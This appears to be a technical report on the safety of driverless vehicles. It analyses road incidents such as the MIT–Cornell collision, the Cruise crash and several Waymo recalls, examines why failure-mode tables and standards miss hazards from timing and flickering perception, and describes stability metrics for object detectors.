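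The car's actual movements still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. Commit2Drive makes a new decision at every step, and nothing ties it to the last one. The driving model SimLingo had the opposite pattern, in which 49.3% of its plans contradicted its statements but only 21.0% of its actual movements did. Agreement within one step is therefore a poor guide to consistency over several seconds. The metric also counts appropriate changes of decision, such as when a car that had decided to slow for a red light drives on after the light turns green.

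### The cost of commitment

A vehicle that keeps to its plan will sometimes keep to the wrong one and react late, as it would with a longer latency. Zeng and colleagues saw this problem in their simulations. When the robot carried out long sequences of actions without new observations, it missed the hole for the table leg or failed to detect that the table had begun to slide.

Most designs therefore need exceptions to the commitment. For example, a planner can check its path for collisions in every cycle and keep the path until a check fails. Uber's one-second action suppression in Tempe had no such exception.

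Commit2Drive allows simple rules to override the learned decision. One rule is to stop or slow down at a red light, and another is to stop when a collision is close. The same planner carries out these decisions without retraining, and a rule takes about 5 milliseconds to produce a decision instead of 36. With both rules active, the driving score on ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6. Ten routes are too few to show that the rules did harm, but the result gives no evidence that they helped.

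An override can also switch back and forth if it depends on a noisy threshold. One solution is to make it easy to start braking and harder to stop braking. In the earlier example with ten planning cycles a second, suppose the car switches from going to stopping at a margin of half a standard deviation, but needs a margin of three to start again. When going and stopping are equally good, it changes its decision about once every 37 seconds. When stopping becomes better by two standard deviations, it switches to stopping in 0.11 seconds on average, faster than with a margin of two in both directions.

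However, the car would spend more than 99% of its time stopped in a situation where going is just as good. This may be acceptable for a few seconds at a crossing. On a motorway or a railway crossing, stopping can itself be dangerous, and a rule that always favours stopping would then be wrong.

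## What loops, standstills and unsafe mode changes have occurred on public roads?

Driverless taxis have set off again beside stopped school buses, blocked streets during a power cut and filled a cul-de-sac while empty. These incidents look like the oscillation, paralysis and loops of simulated robots, but their recorded causes are more varied, including a misplaced track, a rule about not blocking buses and a queue of requests to remote staff.

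The incident with the clearest explanation happened on a closed course, where both teams involved published an analysis of their software.

### Two robots at a junction

In November 2007, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles in California. Cornell's vehicle, Skynet, braked several times while turning at a junction, backed up towards the stop line, and then moved forward again as MIT's vehicle, Talos, was passing it. Talos pulled in ahead of Skynet, and they collided at about 1.5 metres a second. Both vehicles finished the race.

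Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, use the two vehicles' logs to explain each of these moves. Skynet could only plan paths inside a lane boundary that it had drawn from GPS points, and concrete barriers took up much of that space. Its path was therefore near the threshold for being judged blocked, and slight noise in the laser readings could make it seem blocked in one planning cycle and clear one or two cycles later. Skynet's decisions oscillated, and it tapped its brakes each time the path seemed blocked.

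Then a phantom obstacle appeared for about two seconds, long enough for Skynet to switch to a recovery mode for blocked roads. In this mode it first reversed, then ignored small obstacles, and finally ignored the lane boundaries. Its designers had ruled out a second reverse to prevent an endless loop, so Skynet waited. Just as Talos came alongside, another small change in the readings made the path look clear, and Skynet set off. Its planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane boundaries Skynet was using.

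Talos treated Skynet as a stationary object. Its software classed an obstacle as moving only if its measured speed was above 3 metres a second, because a change of viewpoint can make a wall seem to move. An earlier version had tried to recognise vehicles, but during a test that June it briefly lost track of a car waiting at a junction and gave it a new identity when it reappeared. Talos treated the car as a new arrival and went first. The MIT team therefore replaced vehicle labels with "static" and "moving", which avoided that problem but left Talos unable to tell a car about to move from a fixed obstacle.

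The logs also revealed an ordinary bug that made Talos's lane three metres too wide. Without it, Talos would have queued instead of passing.

### Setting off again too soon

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate and published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis (Cruise, 2024).

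Exponent traced the second movement to an error about where the taxi had hit her. The collision software located the impact from the latest tracking data, but the lidar sensors it relied on detected little of her except a raised leg, so it placed her at the side of the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the taxi was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it kept looking for a place to stop. It stopped for good only after the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

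The pedestrian's label had also flickered, but Exponent found that this did not contribute to the second movement. After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a pedestrian, so only the error in her position mattered. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) puts more emphasis on the decision to move at all. The taxi had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away, and then lost track of her. Koopman argues that the taxi should have stayed still until a remote operator approved any further movement. The operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over. A minimum stop of perhaps ten seconds after any collision would have given them a chance to intervene.

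It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been enough, but she landed in the taxi's lane at that moment, so the software would have had to react instantly. The taxi sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, while Koopman points out that the taxi had earlier warnings, such as a pedestrian standing still in a lane of moving traffic.

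From autumn 2025, taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, sometimes stopped or began stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo reported the problem to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software has a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, so a waiting car moved on if the software determined that the car might be in the way. The rule was not new, but it caused this problem only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars had already begun to stop for the bus, so perception of it was probably not the main problem. Waymo fixed the behaviour by giving priority to staying stopped. The report doesn't explain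 what the new prediction method got wrong.

Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reports that Austin alone had counted 20 school-bus citations by 1 December. The city counted from the start of the school year, so its total may include cases with other causes.

A similar failure led to another recall in November 2026. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because some had not stayed stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The cause may differ, since a car has to interpret an officer's gestures as well as decide how long to wait.

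### Loops in Atlanta

In May 2026, residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta told the local station WSB-TV that about 50 empty Waymo cars had driven down the street between six and seven one morning. When a neighbour put a child-safety sign in the road, eight cars got stuck trying to turn around.

Waymo told the station that it had already addressed "this routing behavior". It also told ABC that it had worked with its "fleet partner", according to Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026). This points to a problem with routing or fleet dispatch, the system that directs empty cars. The Atlanta loops are therefore a closed-loop failure but not, on this evidence, a perception failure, since the cars could have kept returning even if they had perceived the street perfectly.

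It is unclear how many of the 50 visits were repeat visits. If 50 different cars each came once, no car was in a behavioural loop, and the problem was dispatch sending them all to the same place. If a few cars kept returning, their instructions probably led them back to the same starting point, like the satnav that kept directing a driver to a closed motorway.

### Standstills

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

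Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day the article describes, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars held up traffic while they waited.

Long waits can build up when cars request help only slightly faster than operators can answer. Ten operators who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, bringing traffic to a standstill even though each request was reasonable. The last car in line will wait another 15 minutes.

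Stopped cars can also block one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently. Waymo did not publish how many cars stopped or how long they waited. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, so some cars may have lost contact with remote staff.

Even less is known about two Waymo cars that stayed put at a traffic light in a video posted in May 2026. In *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, Wilson (2026) reports that the woman behind them said she waited through ten green lights in 50 minutes. That is five minutes per cycle, unusually long for a traffic light, so at least one figure is probably rough. The cars may have failed to recognise the green light, found no acceptable plan, or been waiting for remote staff.

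A fault shared by a whole fleet can stop many cars at once. The Next Web (2026) reports that a system malfunction in April left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stuck in traffic in Wuhan, China.

### Which part of the system failed?

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers another Waymo recall, in which cars could detect a flooded lane on a fast road and slow down without stopping. The fault there was in the response, since detection worked. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also from NHTSA, covers a further Waymo recall, of cars that drove at speed into motorway construction zones. It says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone, and this wording leaves open whether the cause was planning, perception or both.

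| Case | Level at which it failed | Basis for this |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet and Talos, 2007 | Perception and planning | Both teams' logs |
| Cruise, 2023 | Perception, with a map error and the wrong stopping manoeuvre | Outside engineers' review of the logs |
| School buses, 2025 | Prediction and planning | Waymo's recall report |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | Remote assistance | Waymo's statement |
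| Flooded lanes, 2026 | Planning | Waymo's recall report |
| Construction zones, 2026 | Planning, perception or both | Waymo's recall report |
| Atlanta cul-de-sac, 2026 | Routing or fleet dispatch | Waymo's statements |
| Green lights, 2026 | Unknown | A bystander's video |

### Nuisance or danger?

The Atlanta loops were mostly a nuisance, though parents worried about children walking to the school bus. Standstills are usually a nuisance too, but they can be dangerous in an emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo paused its service during the power cut partly to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles.

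A car that moves when it should stay stopped, or enters a closed road, is more directly dangerous than one that loops or stands still. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said that one of them reached 70 mph in the construction lane and that nobody answered his calls for help.

Waymo's cars continued to enter closed motorway lanes that autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight cases between 1 October and 6 November, and three more within days of a software update meant to reduce them. California barred Waymo from its freeways days before the November recalls, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

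These failures are rare compared with the amount of driving. Waymo reported more than 500,000 trips a week in May. At that rate, eleven cases in about six weeks would be one in roughly 270,000 trips. Waymo also says its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* repeats these figures. Waymo calculated them itself, but if they are right, the reduction in injuries would outweigh the harm from many blocked junctions.

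Still, crash statistics leave out incidents in which a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. They also describe past software, and an update can give every car the same new fault within weeks. All 3,067 cars in the school-bus recall had the defect.

### What the logs could settle

Public records rarely establish the mechanism of a failure. A video shows how a car moved but not what its software had detected or planned. A recall report must describe the defect, but the field for its cause can be blank, as in the school-bus report. Regulators may start with little more information than the public has. NHTSA, for example, opened its school-bus investigation after a media report about a single car in Atlanta.

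Exponent found the cause of the Cruise taxi's second movement because it could review perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. But it depended on Cruise for the data and could not guarantee that they were complete. The published report also omits much of the detail on how the software classified collisions, which makes the finding hard for outsiders to check.

To explain a stop or a loop, investigators would need a record of several things for every planning cycle:

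- the detections, with their confidence scores and track identities
- the predicted paths of other road users
- the plans the software considered, and their costs
- the operating mode, and the reason for each change of mode
- messages to and from remote staff and fleet dispatch

Such a log would make it fairly easy to find out why the two cars waited at the green light. If the software's label for the light kept changing between red and green, the problem was in perception. If the label stayed green but waiting always scored slightly better than going, the problem was in planning. An unanswered request would point to remote assistance. In Atlanta, the cars' identities and assigned destinations would show whether the same cars kept returning.

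Engineers could then test the explanation by changing one part of the software and replaying the sensor data through it. As in any open-loop evaluation, the result is valid only until the changed software would have moved the car differently.

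## Why do failure tables miss these hazards, and can extra rows capture them?

Guidance on failure tables already covers timing. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists premature operation, failure to stop at a prescribed time and an intermittent signal as typical failure modes, along with cracks and leaks. According to the foreword of its guidance, analysts may also have to consider sequences of events in time. So an analyst could add rows for a flickering label or a late detection.

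The car industry's 2019 handbook has more categories that can cover these hazards. Its types of failure mode include degraded, intermittent and unintended function, according to *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach* (Rowzee, 2020). A detection that comes and goes is an intermittent function, and braking for a phantom obstacle is an unintended one.

The handbook also has a supplement on monitoring and system response, which covers failures on the road. Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* explains that analysts work out whether the system or its user would notice the failure and what would happen next. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021) includes the supplement, with scales for rating how often a failure occurs and how well the monitoring works. Ansys, which sells software for these analyses, notes that the method separates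 the effect of an undetected failure from the milder effect after the system has responded.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that machine learning needs no new failure modes. They accept that learned components have unusual faults, such as a poor training set, but argue that all these faults raise the rate of incorrect outputs. Most software failures are also incorrect outputs, so they conclude that the existing failure analysis applies.

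This is reasonable for a detector that processes each frame separately, because a flickering label is a series of outputs, some of them wrong. But an analyst can't work out the effect of one wrong output without knowing the outputs around it. The argument also leaves out correct outputs that arrive late and plans that are each reasonable but keep alternating. Salay and colleagues warn that a system's error rate in use may differ from its developers' estimate. During a single encounter with a pedestrian, a detector with a 5% miss rate may miss the pedestrian in every frame. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) question more generally whether established safety-analysis methods suit perception.

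### Three trial rows

A capable analyst might write the following rows. The limits are invented.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the vehicle | Current controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flickers although the object has not changed | Unusual object, such as a person pushing a bicycle | Prediction restarts; the car brakes too late | Tests on recorded drives; alarm after four label changes in a second |
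| Object list arrives more than 0.15 s after the measurement | Overloaded processor | Positions are out of date; the car brakes too late | Timestamps; the car slows down after a missed deadline |
| Planned path alternates between left and right of an obstacle | Nearly equal costs, noisy estimates | The car follows neither path and drives at the obstacle | Switching margin; tests in simulation |

The row for late output works best. A timestamp shows exactly how old each result is, so the software can detect a missed deadline and respond to it. Engineers can also test the response by slowing the processor.

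The flicker row is harder to complete. If the detector misses 5% of frames, the analyst would enter the same occurrence rating whether the misses were independent or persistent. In the earlier example, a ten-frame gap occurred every 52 seconds when misses were persistent and every 34,000 years when they were independent. Tests on recorded drives could reveal the long gaps, but not how the car would respond to them.

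The alarm in this row might have helped in Tempe. Herzberg's label switched several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, and the last chance to stop came at about 2.2 seconds. An alarm at the end of the switching would have left about half a second to begin braking. But the same alarm would slow the car for a bush whose label kept switching, and the row doesn't show how to choose a limit that avoids this.

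The row for plan switching poses a different problem because each plan may be acceptable when the planner chooses it. The analyst therefore has to add another function for the planner, such as keeping to its chosen path. That function needs a second row for the opposite failure, in which the planner keeps to a path that has become dangerous. A larger switching margin reduces switching but makes the planner more likely to stay on a dangerous path. The analyst can list both failures but needs a model of the noise and the traffic to choose the margin.

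### What the cells cannot hold

Each pair of cases below would fall under a single row, although the outcomes differ.

| Missing information | Two cases under one row | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A stopped car goes undetected for eight frames, or for nine | The tracker keeps the car, or loses it |
| Rate | The choice of path flips five times a second, or once in ten seconds | The car follows neither path, or has time to follow each one |
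| Order | Five wrong labels come in one block, or alternate with five right ones | Estimated walking speed is 1.27 m/s, or zero |
| State of the tracker | A position jumps by 30 cm on the eleventh detection, or on the third | The velocity estimate hardly changes, or drops to about zero |
| The vehicle's situation | Braking starts 0.3 s late with a pedestrian 40 m ahead, or 15 m | The car stops in time, or hits her at 16 km/h |

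The nine-frame limit comes from the tracker in the scenario that Salvi and colleagues analyse. The example about label order combines Uber's old rule for label changes with the Kalman filter from the tracking example. Suppose a woman crosses the road at 1.4 metres a second and the detector wrongly labels her "bicycle" in five of ten frames and "pedestrian" in the rest. If the wrong labels come first, the software has five positions under "pedestrian" by the tenth frame, enough to estimate a speed close to her true one. If the same five wrong labels alternate with the correct ones, the software never has more than one position to work from.

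In the example for the vehicle's situation, the car travels at 50 km/h and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 12 metres to stop. It can wait two seconds before braking if the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, but only 0.2 seconds if the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead.

An analyst could avoid these distinctions by always assuming the worst case. Each of the three trial rows would then have a severity of 10, as would almost any other error about a person on the road. This is cautious, but it removes the information engineers need to decide which errors to work on first.

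The table also cannot represent a closed loop. In the handbook's "failure chain", as Rowzee describes it, a cause in a component leads to a failure mode one level up and an effect on the level above that. The chain runs from the part to the whole product and ends there. In an automated vehicle, that final effect is a movement, which changes the next camera image and so the next input to the part. For example, a car that brakes for a phantom obstacle is further from it in the next frame than if it had not braked, and may detect it differently.

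### A million label sequences

One response is to put whole sequences into the table. In a sponsored article promoting the consultancy Omnex, Rowzee mentions an Omnex method that adds simultaneous and sequential causes to the worksheet. This would relax the rule of one failure at a time, but a perception system produces a very large number of sequences.

Suppose a detector can give an object one of four labels: pedestrian, bicycle, vehicle or other. In ten frames, which take one second, the number of possible label sequences is

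$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

An analyst who spent one minute on each sequence would need about ten years of full-time work to write the rows. Three seconds of driving allow $4^{30}$ sequences, about a billion billion, even for one object whose position is always correct.

A failure table can handle a large number of possible events because one row often covers many of them. A lens can crack in many ways, but one row for a cracked lens is usually enough because most cracks blur or distort the image similarly, which the analyst can see without a calculation. Label sequences are harder to group because two that differ in only one frame can have opposite effects, as the nine-frame limit shows.

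An analyst can group the sequences once they know how the software uses them. Under Uber's old rule, the prediction depended on the object's current label and its positions since that label began. If the object moves the same way in every sequence, the million sequences fall into 40 groups, one for each combination of the four possible current labels and the one to ten frames that label has lasted.

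But these groups work only for that rule. A tracker that confirms an object after three detections in the last five frames needs different groups, based on which of those five frames contain a detection. The analyst may have to regroup the sequences whenever engineers change the software.

The 40 groups also leave out what the car has already done. If the software briefly predicted a collision in the fourth frame, the car may have begun to brake. By the tenth frame it would be slower and further from the pedestrian than a car whose software had predicted no collision, even if both sequences belong to the same group. Splitting each group by ten speeds and ten distances would produce 4,000 rows. To fill in the effects, an analyst would need a model of the software, the car and the pedestrian, and running that model would be easier than copying its results into a worksheet.

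### Rules that work as written

A failure mode is a failure to perform a function, so a rule that does what its designers intended has no failure mode, even if it causes a crash.

A failure table can miss a hazard like Uber's action suppression, which held back emergency braking for one second. An analyst would probably list two failure modes: the delay does not start, so a false alarm makes the car brake violently, or the delay lasts too long. In Tempe the delay started on time and lasted one second, so by this definition the function worked, even though it held back the brakes in a real emergency. The rule in MIT's Talos that treated any obstacle slower than 3 metres a second as static also created a hazard while working as defined.

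An analyst can bring such a rule into the table by writing the function more broadly. The Indian standard's definition includes the needs and expectations of customers, and its typical causes include "incorrect algorithm" and "improper software specification". An analyst could have written that Uber's software must predict the path of anything moving across the road. "Predicts that a walking person will stay still" would then be a failure mode, and the rule that discarded her history would be a possible cause.

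The method allows this row but does little to prompt an analyst to write it. The analyst must already suspect a rule that looks sensible and passes its own tests. An analyst who works through the software component by component is more likely to check whether each rule runs correctly than whether it is a good rule.

Some components may never get a detailed safety analysis, because ISO 26262 lets engineers classify a component as needing only ordinary quality management, with no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) calls it a misunderstanding to assume that such components can't cause hazards through insufficient performance. A module that assigns labels might work without a fault and still give the tracker labels that keep changing.

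### When does a fault begin?

ISO 26262 does include a time limit. The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) is the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and respond within this time:

$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{response}} < \text{FTTI}.$$

For example, *FTTI* (2024), an explanatory article, gives a fault-tolerant time interval of 500 milliseconds for unintended acceleration. If a monitor takes 200 milliseconds to detect the fault, the car has less than 300 milliseconds to cut the power.

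Even for conventional electronics, the interval is hard to determine. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) criticises the standard for giving very little guidance on how to identify and divide the interval. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

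In learned perception, the start of the fault is unclear too. In Salvi and colleagues' stopped-car scenario, fourteen misses in a row lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, the interval is 1.4 seconds if the fault begins with the first miss and half a second if it begins when the tracker loses the car. But a single miss is normal for a detector, and most misses end harmlessly.

A timer can catch an unbroken run of misses. It starts at the first miss, resets when the detector finds the object again, and triggers braking if it reaches a limit. But it fails when the misses are spread out, as in the earlier example, where the detector missed a pedestrian in every third frame, so her track never started. The timer would reset after each miss and would not trigger braking before the car reached her. Counting misses over the last second would catch this pattern, but the engineers would first have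 to realise that it was dangerous.

The start of a fault also depends on what engineers count as a miss. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) lists choices that affect the count, such as how to treat hidden objects, which areas matter for safety and how to handle timing. Salvi and colleagues, for instance, treat a miss as hazardous only inside a defined region of interest. Suppose a detector never finds a pedestrian in the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the region extends 30 metres ahead of the car instead of 40, the same fault begins 0.7 seconds later.

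The interval makes little sense for a bad design rule because it starts with a fault. Uber's software already had the rule that discarded tracking history long before the test car encountered Herzberg. If the rule was the fault, the fault began when Uber installed the software. If the fault began when the software first changed her label, the software was working as designed at that moment. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* includes a note that an error can also result from unforeseen operating conditions. That describes the event better, but the interval is still measured from a fault.

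### What newer standards require

ISO 21448, which covers insufficient performance and incomplete specifications, fits these hazards better. A slide presentation by Critical Systems Labs summarizes the standard's subject as whether the specified function is safe enough. By that test, engineers could record Uber's action suppression as a hazard even though it worked as written.

According to ISO's table of contents, one clause of the standard covers possible insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. A triggering condition might be a person pushing a bicycle away from a crosswalk. This is a better starting point than a broken part, but engineers must still work out which sequences of labels the perception system could assign to that person and what the car would do.

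ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, deals with "output insufficiencies" in AI systems. A draft that ISO published has sections on restricting how often they occur and on designing metrics and thresholds. The choice of metric matters because a limit on the share of wrong outputs doesn't distinguish isolated errors from persistent ones, while a limit on the number of wrong outputs in a row does. ISO has marked both standards for revision, and the revisions could make requirements about sequences more explicit.

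UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, addresses timing more directly. The developer has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. According to ULSE, the organisation behind the standard, the developer should explain in the safety case how perception, prediction and braking respond in a given situation and "what timing assumptions are used". UL announced that the second edition, from 2022, also revised the requirements for object tracking.

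Stating a timing assumption could have exposed the weakness in Uber's software. If the engineers had written down that a label must stay the same for 0.1 to 0.3 seconds before the software can predict any movement, they could have used recorded drives to check how long labels lasted.

But UL 4600 doesn't specify how stable a label must be. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes each clause as a requirement followed by prompts that help developers avoid overlooking something important. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, told the magazine that "you can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

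### Which hazards do extra rows catch?

Prompts about timing can make a table more useful. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-armed robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. One of the methods it uses, SHARD, has a table much like an FMEA worksheet. For each service the robot provides, analysts consider five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Early" can mean before a deadline or before another event, such as the patient being ready.

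Many of the hazards found in the X-ray study came from premature actions, mismatched timing and misunderstandings about what the system was doing, rather than from broken components. This supports adding timing rows, though the study also used a control-based method, so the findings can't be credited to the table alone. The X-ray procedure also has clear steps in an obvious order, which a detector producing ten outputs a second lacks, and "early" and "late" don't describe a label that keeps changing.

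The next table sorts the hazards by how much an extra row would help.

| Hazard | What an extra row does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output later than a fixed deadline | Catches it | The software can measure the delay and respond |
| Unbroken run of missed detections | Catches it, if the row states a limit | A timer can count the misses |
| Flickering label or detection | Only names it | The effect depends on the order of labels and on the tracker |
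| Switching between plans | Only names it | The remedy can cause the opposite failure |
| Steering that swings because of delay | Only names it | The effect depends on the whole control loop |
| Harmful rule that works as written | Misses it, unless the analyst defines a broader function | The component has not failed |
| Flicker and delay that are harmful only together | Misses it | The analyst considers one failure at a time |
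| Too many reasonable requests to remote staff | Misses it | No single request is a failure |

Naming a hazard can still be useful. A row for label flicker with a severity of 10 would probably have a high action priority, so the team could not ignore it. They could respond by simulating labels that flicker in many patterns while the car drives towards a crossing pedestrian.

Engineers can look for hazards that the table misses by starting from the vehicle's actions instead of its components. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the control-based method in the mammography study, covers control actions that come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or that last too long (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*). An analyst who applied STPA to Uber's braking command would have had to consider a command that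 came one second too late, even if no component had failed.

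## How is the temporal stability of perception measured?

In an earlier example, a detector found a pedestrian in 20 of 30 frames. The car could still stop for her when all ten misses came at the beginning, but it reached her when the detector missed every third frame. Average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, can be the same in both cases.

To compute average precision, an evaluator compares each detection with the labelled objects in the same frame, then pools the detections from all frames and sorts them by confidence. At any confidence threshold, precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. The order of the frames does not affect the result.

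The score also doesn't reflect the direction of an error. A detection usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled box is high enough. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, it doesn't show which way a box is off. A box that is always slightly too far left can score the same as one that jumps between left and right, although only the second makes a person standing still appear to move.

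### Errors along a track

Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, proposed a metric that follows each labelled object through a video and adds up three errors. The *fragment error* measures how often the object's detection appears or disappears:

$$\text{fragment error of one object} = \frac{\text{changes between detected and missed}}{\text{frames that contain the object} - 1}.$$

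The score for a video is the average over all its objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the first ten of 30 frames, there is one change and the error is 1/29, or 0.03. If it misses every third frame instead, there are 19 changes and the error is 0.66.

The *centre error* measures how much the box shakes. In each frame, the evaluator divides the horizontal error by the width of the labelled box and the vertical error by its height. The centre error is the sum of the standard deviations of these two values over time, averaged over all objects. If a box on a pedestrian 50 centimetres wide alternates between 5 centimetres too far left and 5 too far right, the horizontal standard deviation is 0.1, while a box that is always 20 centimetres too far left has a horizontal standard deviation of zero.

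The *scale and ratio error* does the same for the size and shape of the box. Size matters because some driver-assistance systems use how fast a box grows to estimate the time to a collision. If a box is 100 pixels tall and grows by 2.5 pixels in a tenth of a second, the estimate is about 4 seconds. An error of one pixel in the second box's height changes the estimate to 6.7 seconds if the box is too short, or 2.9 seconds if it is too tall.

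Zhang and Wang tested two detectors on 16 videos, processing each detector's output in eight ways. The correlation between accuracy and each of the three errors was relatively low. Detectors usually produce several overlapping boxes for an object and keep only the one with the highest score. Averaging these boxes instead took little computation and improved both accuracy and stability. Copying detections into neighbouring frames reduced the fragment error, but the researchers copied them both forwards and backwards in time, and a moving car could copy them backwards only by waiting for later frames.

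The fragment error has a serious weakness for safety work because it counts changes but doesn't measure how long a gap lasts. A ten-frame gap in the middle of a track adds two changes, the same as a one-frame gap.

### The Stability Index for 3D detectors

The Stability Index, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their work on stable 3D detection, combines confidence, position, size and heading into one number between 0 and 1. The evaluator takes two frames half a second apart and finds the detection that best matches each labelled object. It then expresses both boxes relative to the object's true position and heading, which removes the object's real movement and leaves only the change in the error.

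The index is

$$\text{SI} = \text{SI}_c \times \frac{\text{SI}_l + \text{SI}_e + \text{SI}_h}{3}.$$

The location term $\text{SI}_l$ is the IoU of the two boxes after the evaluator gives them the same size and heading, so that they differ only in position. The terms for size ($\text{SI}_e$) and heading ($\text{SI}_h$) work the same way, except that a change in heading error of 45 degrees or more scores zero. The confidence term is

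$$\text{SI}_c = \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|c_1-c_2|}{c^{0.99}-c^{0.01}}\right),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two confidence scores. The denominator is the range between the detector's 1st and 99th percentile scores. Without it, a detector could look more stable simply by using a narrower range of scores.

Suppose a detector's scores span a range of 0.9 and its confidence in a car drops from 0.9 to 0.45. Then $\text{SI}_c$ is 0.5. If the box around the car, which is 4.5 metres long, also shifts lengthwise by 0.45 metres, the boxes share 4.05 metres of the 4.95 they cover together, so $\text{SI}_l$ is 0.82. With no change in size or heading error,

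$$\text{SI} = 0.5 \times \frac{0.82 + 1 + 1}{3} \approx 0.47.$$

Almost all of the loss comes from the drop in confidence. With steady confidence, the index would be 0.94. For a tracker, the shift could easily be the worse error, because moving 0.45 metres in half a second looks like a speed of 0.9 metres a second. A drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.45 has no effect on a tracker that accepts every detection above 0.3. A drop from 0.52 to 0.48 lowers the index by only about 4%, but it removes the detection if the threshold is 0.5.

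An object the detector misses in either frame scores zero. This is stricter than the fragment error, which is zero for an object the detector never finds. Neither metric counts false detections, so a phantom obstacle that flickers in front of the car affects neither score.

### Does stability follow accuracy?

Wang and colleagues tested 11 detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of recorded drives, and reported "no evident correlation" between accuracy and stability. The table shows some of their results for vehicles, with both scores out of 100. The accuracy score is average precision adjusted for heading errors.

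| Detector | Sensors | Accuracy | Stability Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Lidar | 72.60 | 81.37 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 73.73 | 80.52 |
| PV R-CNN | Lidar | 75.92 | 83.73 |
| DSVT | Lidar | 78.82 | 84.90 |
| TransFusion | Lidar and cameras | 79.00 | 82.32 |

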